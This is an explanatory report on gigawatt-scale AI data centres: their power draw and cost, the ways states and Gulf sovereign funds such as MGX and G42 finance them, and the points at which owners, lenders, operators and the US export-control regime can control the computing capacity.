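# Public compute infrastructure and large AI data-centre projects funded by sovereign and Gulf capital

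## What a gigawatt data centre is and who can control it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Training makes a model from data; inference is running the finished model for users. Both take computing power, or compute, which the industry measures in chips or in the electrical power they draw. Frontier compute means the largest clusters of advanced AI chips, the kind developers use for the most capable models. American technology companies own or rent most of it. Governments and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, or PIF) now pay for some of the largest new sites, at home and abroad. Many governments also pay for public compute, which is capacity that a state owns, buys or reserves for research, public services or domestic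 companies.

Politicians often defend this spending as a way to gain compute sovereignty, which is a state's ability to decide how people use AI computing capacity, whether through territory, ownership or supply. Paying for a data centre does not guarantee that ability. The land, buildings and chips often belong to different parties, and the customer may be another party again. At a large campus in Abilene, Texas, the start-up Crusoe builds the data centre with outside investors, the cloud company Oracle reportedly rents it, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, buys the processing, according to *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI's biggest data centre* (Hemmadi, 2025). A state could take any of these roles, and its control over the computing capacity would depend on which one it took.

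### Chips, racks, cooling and power

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells them in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Nvidia's specification, one GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, with internal links that carry 130 terabytes a second. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange data. Cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can train a single model.

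Packing chips this tightly produces a great deal of heat. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites, the processors in one such rack use more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a conventional data centre commonly uses 10 kW. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so builders run liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and expel it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. Electricity comes through a substation from the grid, an on-site power plant, or both, and rows of generators, usually diesel, provide backup during outages.

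Companies give the size of data centres in watts because power limits a site and stays the same over its life. Owners replace the chips every few years but keep the grid connection, which can take years to obtain. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Quartz (2026) equates this to the output of a large nuclear power plant, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that it is enough for around a million American homes. Watts are a poor guide to how much computing a site does, however, because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that one cluster in Abu Dhabi will have eight times as much computing power at its full gigawatt as at its first 200 MW, using five times the electricity.

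### From chips to terawatt-hours

That cluster, Stargate UAE, can serve as a worked example. The companies behind it announced a 200 MW first phase in May 2025 without saying how many machines it would hold. A Reuters report, published in Asharq Al-Awsat as *'Stargate UAE' AI Datacenter to Begin Operation in 2026*, calculated roughly 1,400 racks and 100,000 chips from an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce of about 140 kW per GB300 rack. That estimate is reasonable, though at the upper end. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) gives a range of 130 to 140 kW, and Lenovo lists 136 kW for its own version of the rack, with 118 kW cooled by liquid and 18 kW by air.

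At 72 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill 1,389 racks, and at 140 kW per rack the computing load is just under 195 MW. The site as a whole needs more, for cooling and for the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. The ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment is called power usage effectiveness. The example assumes a ratio of 1.18, which gives a total of about 229 MW. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an American average of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities in 2023, against 1.43 for data centres of all kinds. *Intelligent CIO Middle East* gave 1.4 for Khazna, the Abu Dhabi company that builds and runs most of the large sites there. At that ratio the site would draw 272 MW, and 1.18 may be optimistic in a desert summer.

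Multiplying 229 MW by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 2.0 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours). Few sites run flat out all year. A cost model by Epoch AI assumes 71% use, the average of four published estimates, and at 70% the annual figure falls to 1.4 TWh. The rest is multiplication:

| | 100,000 chips | 1 GW of computing load | 5 GW of computing load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks | 1,389 | 7,143 | 35,714 |
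| GB300 chips | 100,000 | 514,000 | 2.57 million |
| Power for the whole site (× 1.18) | 229 MW | 1.18 GW | 5.9 GW |
| Electricity a year at 100% use | 2.0 TWh | 10.3 TWh | 51.7 TWh |
| Electricity a year at 70% use | 1.4 TWh | 7.2 TWh | 36.2 TWh |

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) consumed about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which its data centres used about 3 TWh, according to Andrea Zanon, an adviser writing in The National. Zanon calculates that a 5 GW campus would add demand equal to a quarter of national consumption. This assumes that the whole site draws 5 GW at full load. If the 5 GW covers only the computing load, the added demand would equal 30% of national consumption at full load, or 21% at 70% use. Companies seldom say in their announcements which figure they mean, and the difference for one 5 GW campus is nearly a gigawatt of generating capacity.

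### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the most detailed public estimate of the capital cost, $38 billion per gigawatt of computing load. Servers and network account for $26 billion, and the other $12 billion covers land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and utility connections. These figures are for a site that takes its power from the grid, so a dedicated power station would add to the cost.

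Two projects in Abu Dhabi give a price for that. A 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra, meant for data centres, costs $980 million, as MEES, an energy newsletter, reported. At the other end, Masdar (2026), the emirate's state-owned renewable energy company, is spending $6.1 billion on solar panels and batteries that should deliver 1 GW around the clock. Scaling both up by 1.18, to match a gigawatt of computing load, gives this budget:

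| Part | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Servers and network | 26 |
| Land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, utility works | 12 |
| Power station | 1.2 (gas) to 7.2 (solar and batteries) |
| Total | 39 to 45 |

Gas looks cheap in such a table because the table leaves out the cost of fuel. The $12 billion also includes spending on power equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that generators, turbines, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies together made up about 15% of total spending, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

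Bernstein's estimates are higher. By June 2026 it put the cost at about $47 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of racks, with $32 billion for the racks and $15 billion for the physical plant, as Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Its figure for Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300, was $40.5 billion. Bernstein counts gigawatts of total site power. Epoch AI's figure on that basis is about $30 billion, so the gap between the two is larger than it first appears. Epoch AI applies one price per watt to every generation of chips because it finds that the price has hardly changed, whereas Bernstein expects it to rise, mainly because of memory, which makes up about a third of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack.

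In June 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, up from $20 to $30 billion at first, and said it would soon reach $80 to $100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026). In October he gave a figure of $50 billion, including land, power and the building shell, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Epoch AI's $38 billion is a reasonable guide to the cost of a site full of GB300 racks, but a government budgeting for racks that will arrive in 2027 would do better to start from Bernstein's $47 billion.

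The published costs of individual projects vary far more than this, mostly because they cover different things. Crusoe (2025) described a $15 billion joint venture to fund the 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, while Epoch AI puts the same campus at $32 billion. The figures can both be right if the joint venture's excludes servers and network. It comes to $12.5 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly Epoch AI's allowance for everything else, and Sacra, a research firm, described Oracle as delivering the Nvidia racks.

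Reports also differ on how much of a project a figure covers. The UAE's minister for AI said in January 2026 that the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). That is $6 billion per gigawatt, half of what Epoch AI allows for land and buildings alone. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, applied the same $30 billion to the first gigawatt only, which is much more plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion.

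### How states pay

A state can put money into such a project in several ways, and most large projects combine them. The simplest is direct purchase, in which a ministry or public agency buys and owns the machines, and perhaps the building. Ownership gives the state the widest rights, but the hardware ages fast, so a government that buys chips once and has no budget to replace them owns a frontier machine for only a few years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

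Sovereign wealth funds usually invest through equity. They buy shares either in a company that builds many data centres or in a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own and finance one project and keeps its debts separate from those of its sponsors. The shares give the fund a claim on profits and a vote. A relatively small amount of equity can support a large project if the rest is borrowed. Masdar put $1 billion of its own money into the solar and battery plant and borrowed the other $5.1 billion from 13 banks.

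States set up development banks to finance projects of public interest. These banks lend where commercial banks hesitate, or they lend for longer or at lower rates. Borrowers must repay them before shareholders receive anything, but lenders normally have no vote. Some development banks also lend abroad alongside commercial banks. For example, KfW IPEX-Bank, a subsidiary of Germany's state development bank, is one of Masdar's 13 lenders.

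A government can also spend nothing at the start and instead commit to buying computing time for years. It becomes an anchor customer, which agrees early to take a large share of the capacity so that the builder can borrow against the contract. Private companies do the same. Data Center Dynamics reported that Crusoe's first two buildings in Abilene were "already fully leased" when their financing was announced, and Sacra puts the project's funding at $9.6 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, under a 15-year lease. Gulf governments have used this method for electricity. The gas plant at Al Dhafra has a 24-year contract with the state power buyer, EWEC, and banks lent about 85% of its cost, according to Darasha at the news service Zawya. The buyer gets the use described in the contract and bears the risk that in ten years computing time will sell for less than the agreed price.

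Outsiders most easily overlook a state's contributions of land and power, because these need not appear in a project's published cost. The state may lease a plot cheaply, speed up permits, or have a state utility build a power station next door. TAQA, Abu Dhabi's state-controlled utility, will build, own and operate the Al Dhafra plant. Zanon argues that this joint planning of power plants, grid and demand is a bigger advantage for the UAE than cheap energy. The argument is plausible given the contrast with the United States, where about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection.

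### Six points of control

These payments buy influence at different points in a project. Somebody can allow a data centre to work or prevent it from working at six points: finance, site and power, chip supply, operation, use of capacity, and law.

Investors and lenders have the most control before construction begins, when they can refuse to fund the project. Lenders usually release a construction loan in instalments, so they can withhold the next one within days or weeks if the builder misses a target. Once the site is running, investors and lenders have less control. If the special purpose vehicle defaults, lenders can seize its assets, but that takes months or longer and they would still need someone to run the machines. A majority shareholder can replace the management at a board meeting, while a fund with a 10% stake can ask questions but can be outvoted.

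Whoever holds the land, the permits and the grid connection can stop a finished data centre from operating. Khazna's chief commercial officer said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the project also needs "the power generation, the transmission, the distribution to the site". A new power plant takes about two years even where the state is in a hurry, but cutting off the supply takes seconds and leaves the site on backup generators until their fuel runs out. Supply can also be reduced rather than cut off. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a developer accepts a much lower load for 1% to 5% of the time, during peak demand, in exchange for a connection it would not otherwise get. Cutting power is a crude way to control what people do with AI, though, because it stops every customer in the building, including the state's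 own agencies.

Nvidia and its few competitors control the supply of chips, but the American government has power over them because it can require a licence to export advanced AI chips made by American companies. It can refuse a shipment overnight, but it cannot as easily reach chips that have already arrived, which keep working. The damage from a refusal therefore builds up over years, as the installed machines age and competitors move to better ones. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations per second as a Blackwell rack. A quota also takes effect gradually. At 100,000 chips a year, a builder would need about five years to fill one gigawatt with GB300 racks. Because buyers have few alternatives, the American government can also ask for things that have little to do with the data centre. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut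 its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The operator is the company that runs the machines day to day, and it may be neither their owner nor their user. Often the job is split between one company that manages the building, including its cooling and physical security, and a cloud company that manages the servers and the software that assigns work to them. The cloud operator has the fastest and most precise control, because it can open, limit or suspend one customer's account within minutes without affecting the others. Operators may also be able to access the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Encryption and strict access rules reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. An owner who distrusts the operator can dismiss it, but finding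 and training a replacement that can run 100,000 chips would probably take months.

Contracts determine who can use a data centre's capacity. The customer who has reserved the chips decides which models to train on them and whom to serve, and can stop its own work at any time. It can also resell spare time or leave it idle to keep it from a rival. The owner of the building generally cannot interfere until the contract ends, which may be 15 years away, unless it has reserved some capacity for itself or negotiated a right to take capacity back in an emergency. For a state that wants computing time for its universities or ministries, such a clause may be more useful than owning shares. Outsiders can rarely find out whether a contract includes one. Epoch AI notes that these arrangements are often secret, and that even a complete physical analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how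 much of it they use.

A data centre is usually subject to the laws of more than one state. The host country can inspect the site, demand data, order a shutdown or take the site over. This may take a day by emergency decree, or months or years through legislation and courts. The host can also grant exemptions, such as promising a foreign customer that local authorities will not access its data. But the operator's home country keeps its own powers. American authorities can use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to require an American cloud company to hand over data it holds abroad, and American export rules can attach conditions to chips long after they have left the country. If one government orders such a company to cut off a customer and the other orders it to continue service, which order it obeys will depend a good deal on where it keeps its staff and assets, and on which government licenses its next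 shipment of chips.

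## 2018 to 2024: Gulf AI companies and the first American conditions on chips

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, entered AI with oil money and with suppliers from both China and the United States. The UAE Embassy in Washington (2024) describes the policy as a shift from oil and gas to data and compute. The emirate had capital, land and energy from the start but had to import the chips. Between 2023 and 2025, the American government worked out what it wanted in return for them.

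### G42 and its backers

G42, the company at the centre of this effort, began in 2018. It sells cloud computing, data-centre capacity and AI services to governments and large companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. He was also the country's national security adviser, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

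The Californian investment firm Silver Lake invested in G42 in 2021, according to The National's *Silver Lake invests in Abu Dhabi's AI and cloud computing company G42*. Silver Lake's co-chief executive joined G42's board, which already included the heads of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and of Abu Dhabi's finance department, according to the firm's announcement. G42 is not publicly traded, and outsiders describe its ownership differently. The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* describes it as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, while Microsoft calls it "the UAE's sovereign AI company". The distinction probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because the officials on G42's board also manage much of the emirate's public money.

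G42 also bought Khazna, which builds data centres and leases space, power and cooling wholesale to customers who bring their own computers. The purchase gave G42 sites, but the company still needed a supplier for the computers.

Some of G42's early suppliers were Chinese. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips under American sanctions, provided the company's technology infrastructure, according to a New York Times report that Fortune (2023) summarised. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee later wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had built close business ties with the Chinese genetics company BGI. G42's investment arm also held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

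Because of these ties, American officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology and the genetic data of millions of people, including Americans, to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. The Decoder's account of the newspaper's findings attributes these fears to unnamed officials and presents them as concerns about what G42 might do. The fears were serious enough that the CIA prepared a classified report on Xiao and the Biden administration pressed G42 to break with Huawei.

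In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. He explained the decision as a commercial necessity: "We cannot work with both sides," as Fortune quoted the interview. By February 2024, G42's investment arm had also sold its Chinese holdings.

### Emirati models on American machines

By then Abu Dhabi had its own language models. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released the first large Falcon models in 2023 and let anyone download the weights. It trained the biggest, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud. G42 produced Jais, a model for Arabic and English, with the Californian chipmaker Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Neither project needed a large data centre in the UAE.

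Jais ran on a machine G42 had helped to pay for. In July 2023 Cerebras (2023) announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine supercomputers. The first linked 64 Cerebras systems in Santa Clara, California, and could do four exaflops, or four billion billion calculations a second, at the modest precision AI training needs. *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers* (Shilov, 2023) reported that the full network would provide 36 exaflops and cost more than $900 million, with the first three machines in the United States and the rest around the world.

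Condor Galaxy divided control in a way that suited the US government. G42 supplied money and could use the machine. Cerebras supplied the chips and ran the machine in the United States under American law, which it presented as a guarantee that hostile states could not use it. The arrangement also avoided the export rules. Cerebras held a licence to send its systems to G42 in the UAE, but every system G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was for data centres in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras Files for IPO as It Challenges Nvidia in AI Chips* (2024).

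Cerebras depended on G42 for 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024 (about $119 million of $136 million). That might have given G42 considerable influence, but the relationship caused problems for Cerebras when it tried to go public. American regulators examined its ties to G42, the listing was delayed, and G42 eventually gave up its small stake while remaining the biggest customer, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* reported.

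Export rules at the time covered chips and the systems that contained them but not remote use of that hardware, so a foreign customer could train a model on a machine in California and take the weights home. The Commerce Department showed some concern about this in January 2024 by proposing that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

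### Export licences reach the Gulf

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first sign that it would extend these controls to the Gulf came in a quarterly filing by Nvidia in August 2023. Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required licences for sales of some A100 and H100 chips, its best at the time, to certain customers in the Middle East. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips* noted that the filing did not name the countries. The Commerce Department said it had not blocked any chip sales to the region.

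In October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to three lists of countries through a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Gulf states were on one of these lists, Country Group D:4, which the United States had drawn up years earlier out of concern about missile technology. The rule's stated aim was to restrict China's access to chips, and covering more countries made it harder for Chinese buyers to obtain them through third countries. In its notice to investors, Nvidia (2023) named Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the places affected and listed products from the H100 down to the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games.

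As written, the requirement was mild for the Gulf. Under the rule, officials were to presume approval for most destinations on the lists, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They were to presume denial for China itself.

Under the licence requirement, a seller could not ship chips until it had applied for a licence, several government departments had reviewed the buyer and the intended use, and it had accepted any conditions they attached. Nvidia warned that it might not get a licence or a timely answer, but it expected little short-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. Delays therefore hurt mostly the Gulf buyers, who lost months in a market where each generation of chips leads for only a year or two, while Nvidia could sell the same chips to somebody else.

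Despite the presumption of approval, US officials had for several weeks delayed or not answered applications to export AI chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in May 2024 (AJOT, *US Is Slowing AI Chip Exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*). The officials wanted time for a national security review of AI development in the region. Ties to China outside the data centre were also still an issue. Al-Monitor (2024) pointed out that a fund linked to the Saudi state had just announced an investment in a Chinese rival of OpenAI.

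### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Abu Dhabi had little need for the money. The deal also included commitments, which were more valuable because they could persuade American officials to allow chips into the United Arab Emirates.

The Financial Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Huawei's hardware from its AI infrastructure as part of the deal, and that the investment required negotiation with the Biden administration. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) relayed both points and a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to reduce its presence in China. The deal thus formalised a choice G42 had already made. Microsoft (2024) did not mention China in its announcement.

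G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This put much of G42's operations on systems run by an American company. The Emirati side kept some control over data through Core42, a G42 subsidiary that runs software on top of Azure to enforce UAE rules on where data may go and who may see it. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, planned to use Azure with Core42's software for its own systems.

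The commitments are in a document called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are the two companies. They wrote it in close consultation with both governments, and Microsoft says that it also took suggestions from members of both parties in Congress. The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
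- export controls and the transfer of technology
- data protection and responsible use of AI
- checks on who their customers are

Microsoft calls the agreement binding but has not publicly named a penalty for breaching it. The American government could enforce it mainly by withholding the next export licence, which gave it little control over chips already delivered. Microsoft's role as operator partly made up for this.

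The United States took until December 2024, eight months after the deal, to approve chip exports to a site in the UAE that Microsoft would operate and G42 would use, according to AGBI. Microsoft says the licences it obtained under Biden let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country. That was about five times what the Technology Innovation Institute had rented to train Falcon 180B, and enough to train large models, but far smaller than the campuses of the following year. A licence that the Trump administration granted in September 2025 covered almost three times as much.

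Condor Galaxy's machines were in California, while the Microsoft arrangement put machines in the Gulf with an American company in charge of them. This gave the UAE the power to tax, inspect or shut down the site, and gave local users faster service, but the UAE still had no right to decide alone who could use the chips.

### MGX

On 11 March 2024, a month before the Microsoft deal, a new Abu Dhabi government council on AI and advanced technology announced MGX, an investment company with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and MGX. G42's announcement, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, listed three fields for MGX: AI infrastructure such as data centres, semiconductors, and AI models and applications. Mubadala had already invested in the chip designer AMD and, in 2009, created the chip manufacturer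 GlobalFoundries.

People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia, that MGX would make its own deals, at first with new money from the Abu Dhabi government, and could have more than $100 billion in assets within a few years. MGX did not take over its founders' existing holdings. Its first chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, had run direct investments at Mubadala.

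MGX had an advantage over G42 because it could invest in frontier compute without moving any chips. A company needs an export licence to install chips in Abu Dhabi, but an investor does not need one to buy shares in an American data centre. The investor still faces other checks, including an American review of foreign investments for security risks. From January 2025 MGX invested this way on a very large scale. The drawback is that the machines stay under American jurisdiction, and a shareholder cannot move them to its own country.

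### The AI Diffusion Rule

Microsoft's agreement covered two companies in one country, but the Biden administration tried in its last days to set similar terms worldwide. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 13 January 2025 and built on the earlier chip controls, as described in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries.

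The 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could buy none. About 120 countries in a middle tier faced limits on how many they could buy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This tier included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, along with Israel, India and Switzerland.

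The limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" between 2025 and 2027. A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit came to about 50,000 H100s. The newer GB300 scores at least two and a half times as much, so a country could have imported at most 20,000 of them, a fifth of what the first phase of Stargate UAE requires.

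Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the limit, and a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. Companies that met strict security standards could also apply for an authorisation outside the national limit. With one, a large American cloud company could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in any one middle-tier country, and a company from a middle-tier country, such as G42, could obtain the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s over two years. As with the Microsoft agreement, the American government would allow more chips in return for tighter security, but now on published terms.

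The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. This partly closed the gap that Condor Galaxy had exposed. It would not have affected Falcon, because anyone could download the model and its training used less than a twentieth of the computing set as the threshold.

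The rule's defenders in the Biden administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through countries with weak controls, either physically or through rented access. They also wanted to keep the largest training clusters from moving beyond the reach of American law to places with cheap energy and state money. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the changes would create secure conditions for AI to spread. Published quotas could also help buyers, who had spent much of 2024 waiting for decisions on individual licences.

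Critics opposed the rule on trade and diplomatic grounds. Nvidia argued that it would damage American competitiveness without improving security. Microsoft accepted the security standards but objected to the quantity limits because it thought they would make friendly countries doubt their supply of chips and turn to China. The Trump administration later said the rule would burden companies with paperwork and insult dozens of governments by placing them in a second tier.

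The warning about China was weaker for 2025 than for later years. Huawei could make few advanced chips and sold most of them in China. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 that year. G42 had also shown in 2023 that it would give up Chinese suppliers to keep American ones. But it did so expecting large numbers of American chips, and a tight limit would have reduced the reward for the same choice. The objection about second-tier status was stronger in the Gulf, where governments had money ready for projects far larger than the basic limit allowed.

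Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The withdrawal removed the quotas but left the October 2023 licence requirement in place, so every large Gulf order still needed individual approval. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to begin a tour of the region. His administration was considering whether to let the UAE buy more than a million of Nvidia's best chips, although some American officials doubted that it was wise to send such technology to Gulf states with questionable human-rights records, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over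 a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025).

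## From January 2025: sovereign funds as shareholders in data centres and AI companies

While American officials were deciding how many chips to allow into the Gulf, Gulf funds were buying stakes in projects elsewhere. How much control the funds get depends on how each investment is structured, and the structures used in 2025 and 2026 differ considerably.

### Stargate in the United States

OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced the Stargate Project at the White House on 21 January 2025. They described a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion at once. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) named four equity funders but did not say how much each would pay. The news site The Information reported figures within days, which Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest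 $19bn in Stargate* relayed:

| Founder | Reported money | Role |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $19 billion, for about 40% | Finance; its founder, Masayoshi Son, is chairman |
| OpenAI | $19 billion, for about 40% | Operations; uses the computing |
| Oracle | Part of a combined $7 billion | Equity; helps build and operate the computers |
| MGX | The rest of the $7 billion | Equity |

The four sums total $45 billion, leaving $55 billion to raise for the first stage alone. The founders planned to borrow part of the money, with SoftBank raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Even if MGX had paid the whole $7 billion, it would have owned only about 16% of the equity.

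In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not secured a single data centre and that Oracle and MGX had made no concrete promises, according to The Decoder. Three people involved told The Information that by February 2026 the joint venture still had no staff and was developing no sites, because OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank could not agree on who was responsible for what (cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*).

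As far as public reports show, the joint venture has paid for none of the sites that carry its name. "Stargate" has become a label for separate deals between OpenAI and one or two partners. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites with a planned capacity of about 7 GW. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million directly in SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build and run a 1.2 GW site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. The only other investor that SB Energy (2026) named was the asset manager Ares. Some sites have barely been developed. At Lordstown, Ohio, satellite images from February 2026 showed cleared land but no large data centre under construction, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

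A Reuters report, published by CNA as *OpenAI, SoftBank invest $1 billion in SB Energy as Stargate buildout expands*, still listed MGX among the project's major investors that January. MGX has not published how much it paid, if anything, so its place on the list of founders is weak evidence that it owns any American computing capacity. A company it helped to buy provides much better evidence.

### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned

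BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, set up the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in 2024 with MGX, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners, which is now BlackRock's infrastructure arm. AIP aims to raise $30 billion of equity and support up to $100 billion of investment in total by borrowing the rest.

A smaller project with the same proportions shows what this does for a shareholder. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lenders supply $7 billion, and a sovereign fund supplies a third of the remaining $3 billion:

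| | Money | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $7 billion | 70% | none |
| Sovereign fund | $1 billion | 10% | 33.3% |
| Other shareholders | $2 billion | 20% | 66.7% |

The fund holds a third of the equity, and equity makes up 30% of the capital, so the fund provides 10% of the capital (1/3 × 30%). It still has a third of the votes, because lenders have none. If it invested just over $1.5 billion, or 15% of the cost, it could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

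Many companies require a two-thirds majority for their largest decisions, such as a merger. With exactly a third of the shares, the fund cannot block such a decision, because the other shareholders hold the two-thirds needed to pass it. One more share would give the fund a veto, unless the shareholders' agreement sets other thresholds.

Debt magnifies losses as well. If the data centre's value falls by 10%, to $9 billion, the lenders are still owed $7 billion and the fund has lost a third of its investment. A 30% fall wipes out the whole investment. Because chips lose value quickly, lenders usually write limits on dividends and new borrowing into the loan, which restrict what the shareholders can do with their votes.

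AIP made its first purchase on 21 July 2026. Together with MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners, it bought all the shares of Aligned Data Centers, a Texan company with 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America, according to a statement carried by the Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026). The campuses have 6.4 GW of "operational and planned" capacity, but the statement gives no breakdown. The price of about $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debts, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares.

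The price is $6.3 billion per gigawatt, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for land, buildings and electrical equipment. That makes sense if much of the 6.4 GW is not yet built. The buyers also committed $5 billion for expansion. If Aligned borrows in the proportion that AIP plans, the $5 billion would support nearly $17 billion of construction, enough for the land, buildings and electrical equipment of about 1.4 GW.

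MGX invested in Aligned both directly and as a member of AIP, but the consortium has not published how it divided the shares. The owners can choose Aligned's management, decide where it builds and approve its next large leases. They kept the chief executive and promised the company operational independence. Aligned's customers are large technology and cloud companies, according to CNA's *BlackRock-backed group commits $5 billion for Aligned Data Centers after completing acquisition*, and they decide what runs on the machines. The purchase gives MGX a claim on rents and a say in where American capacity grows. It also counts as investment in the United States, and the UAE promised in May 2025 to match its data centres at home with such investment.

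### The French campus

French President Macron and the president of the UAE announced an AI partnership in February 2025. Three months later, MGX formed a joint venture with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral, and Nvidia, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). MGX owns a majority of the venture, and the partners plan a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, 45 km south-east of Paris.

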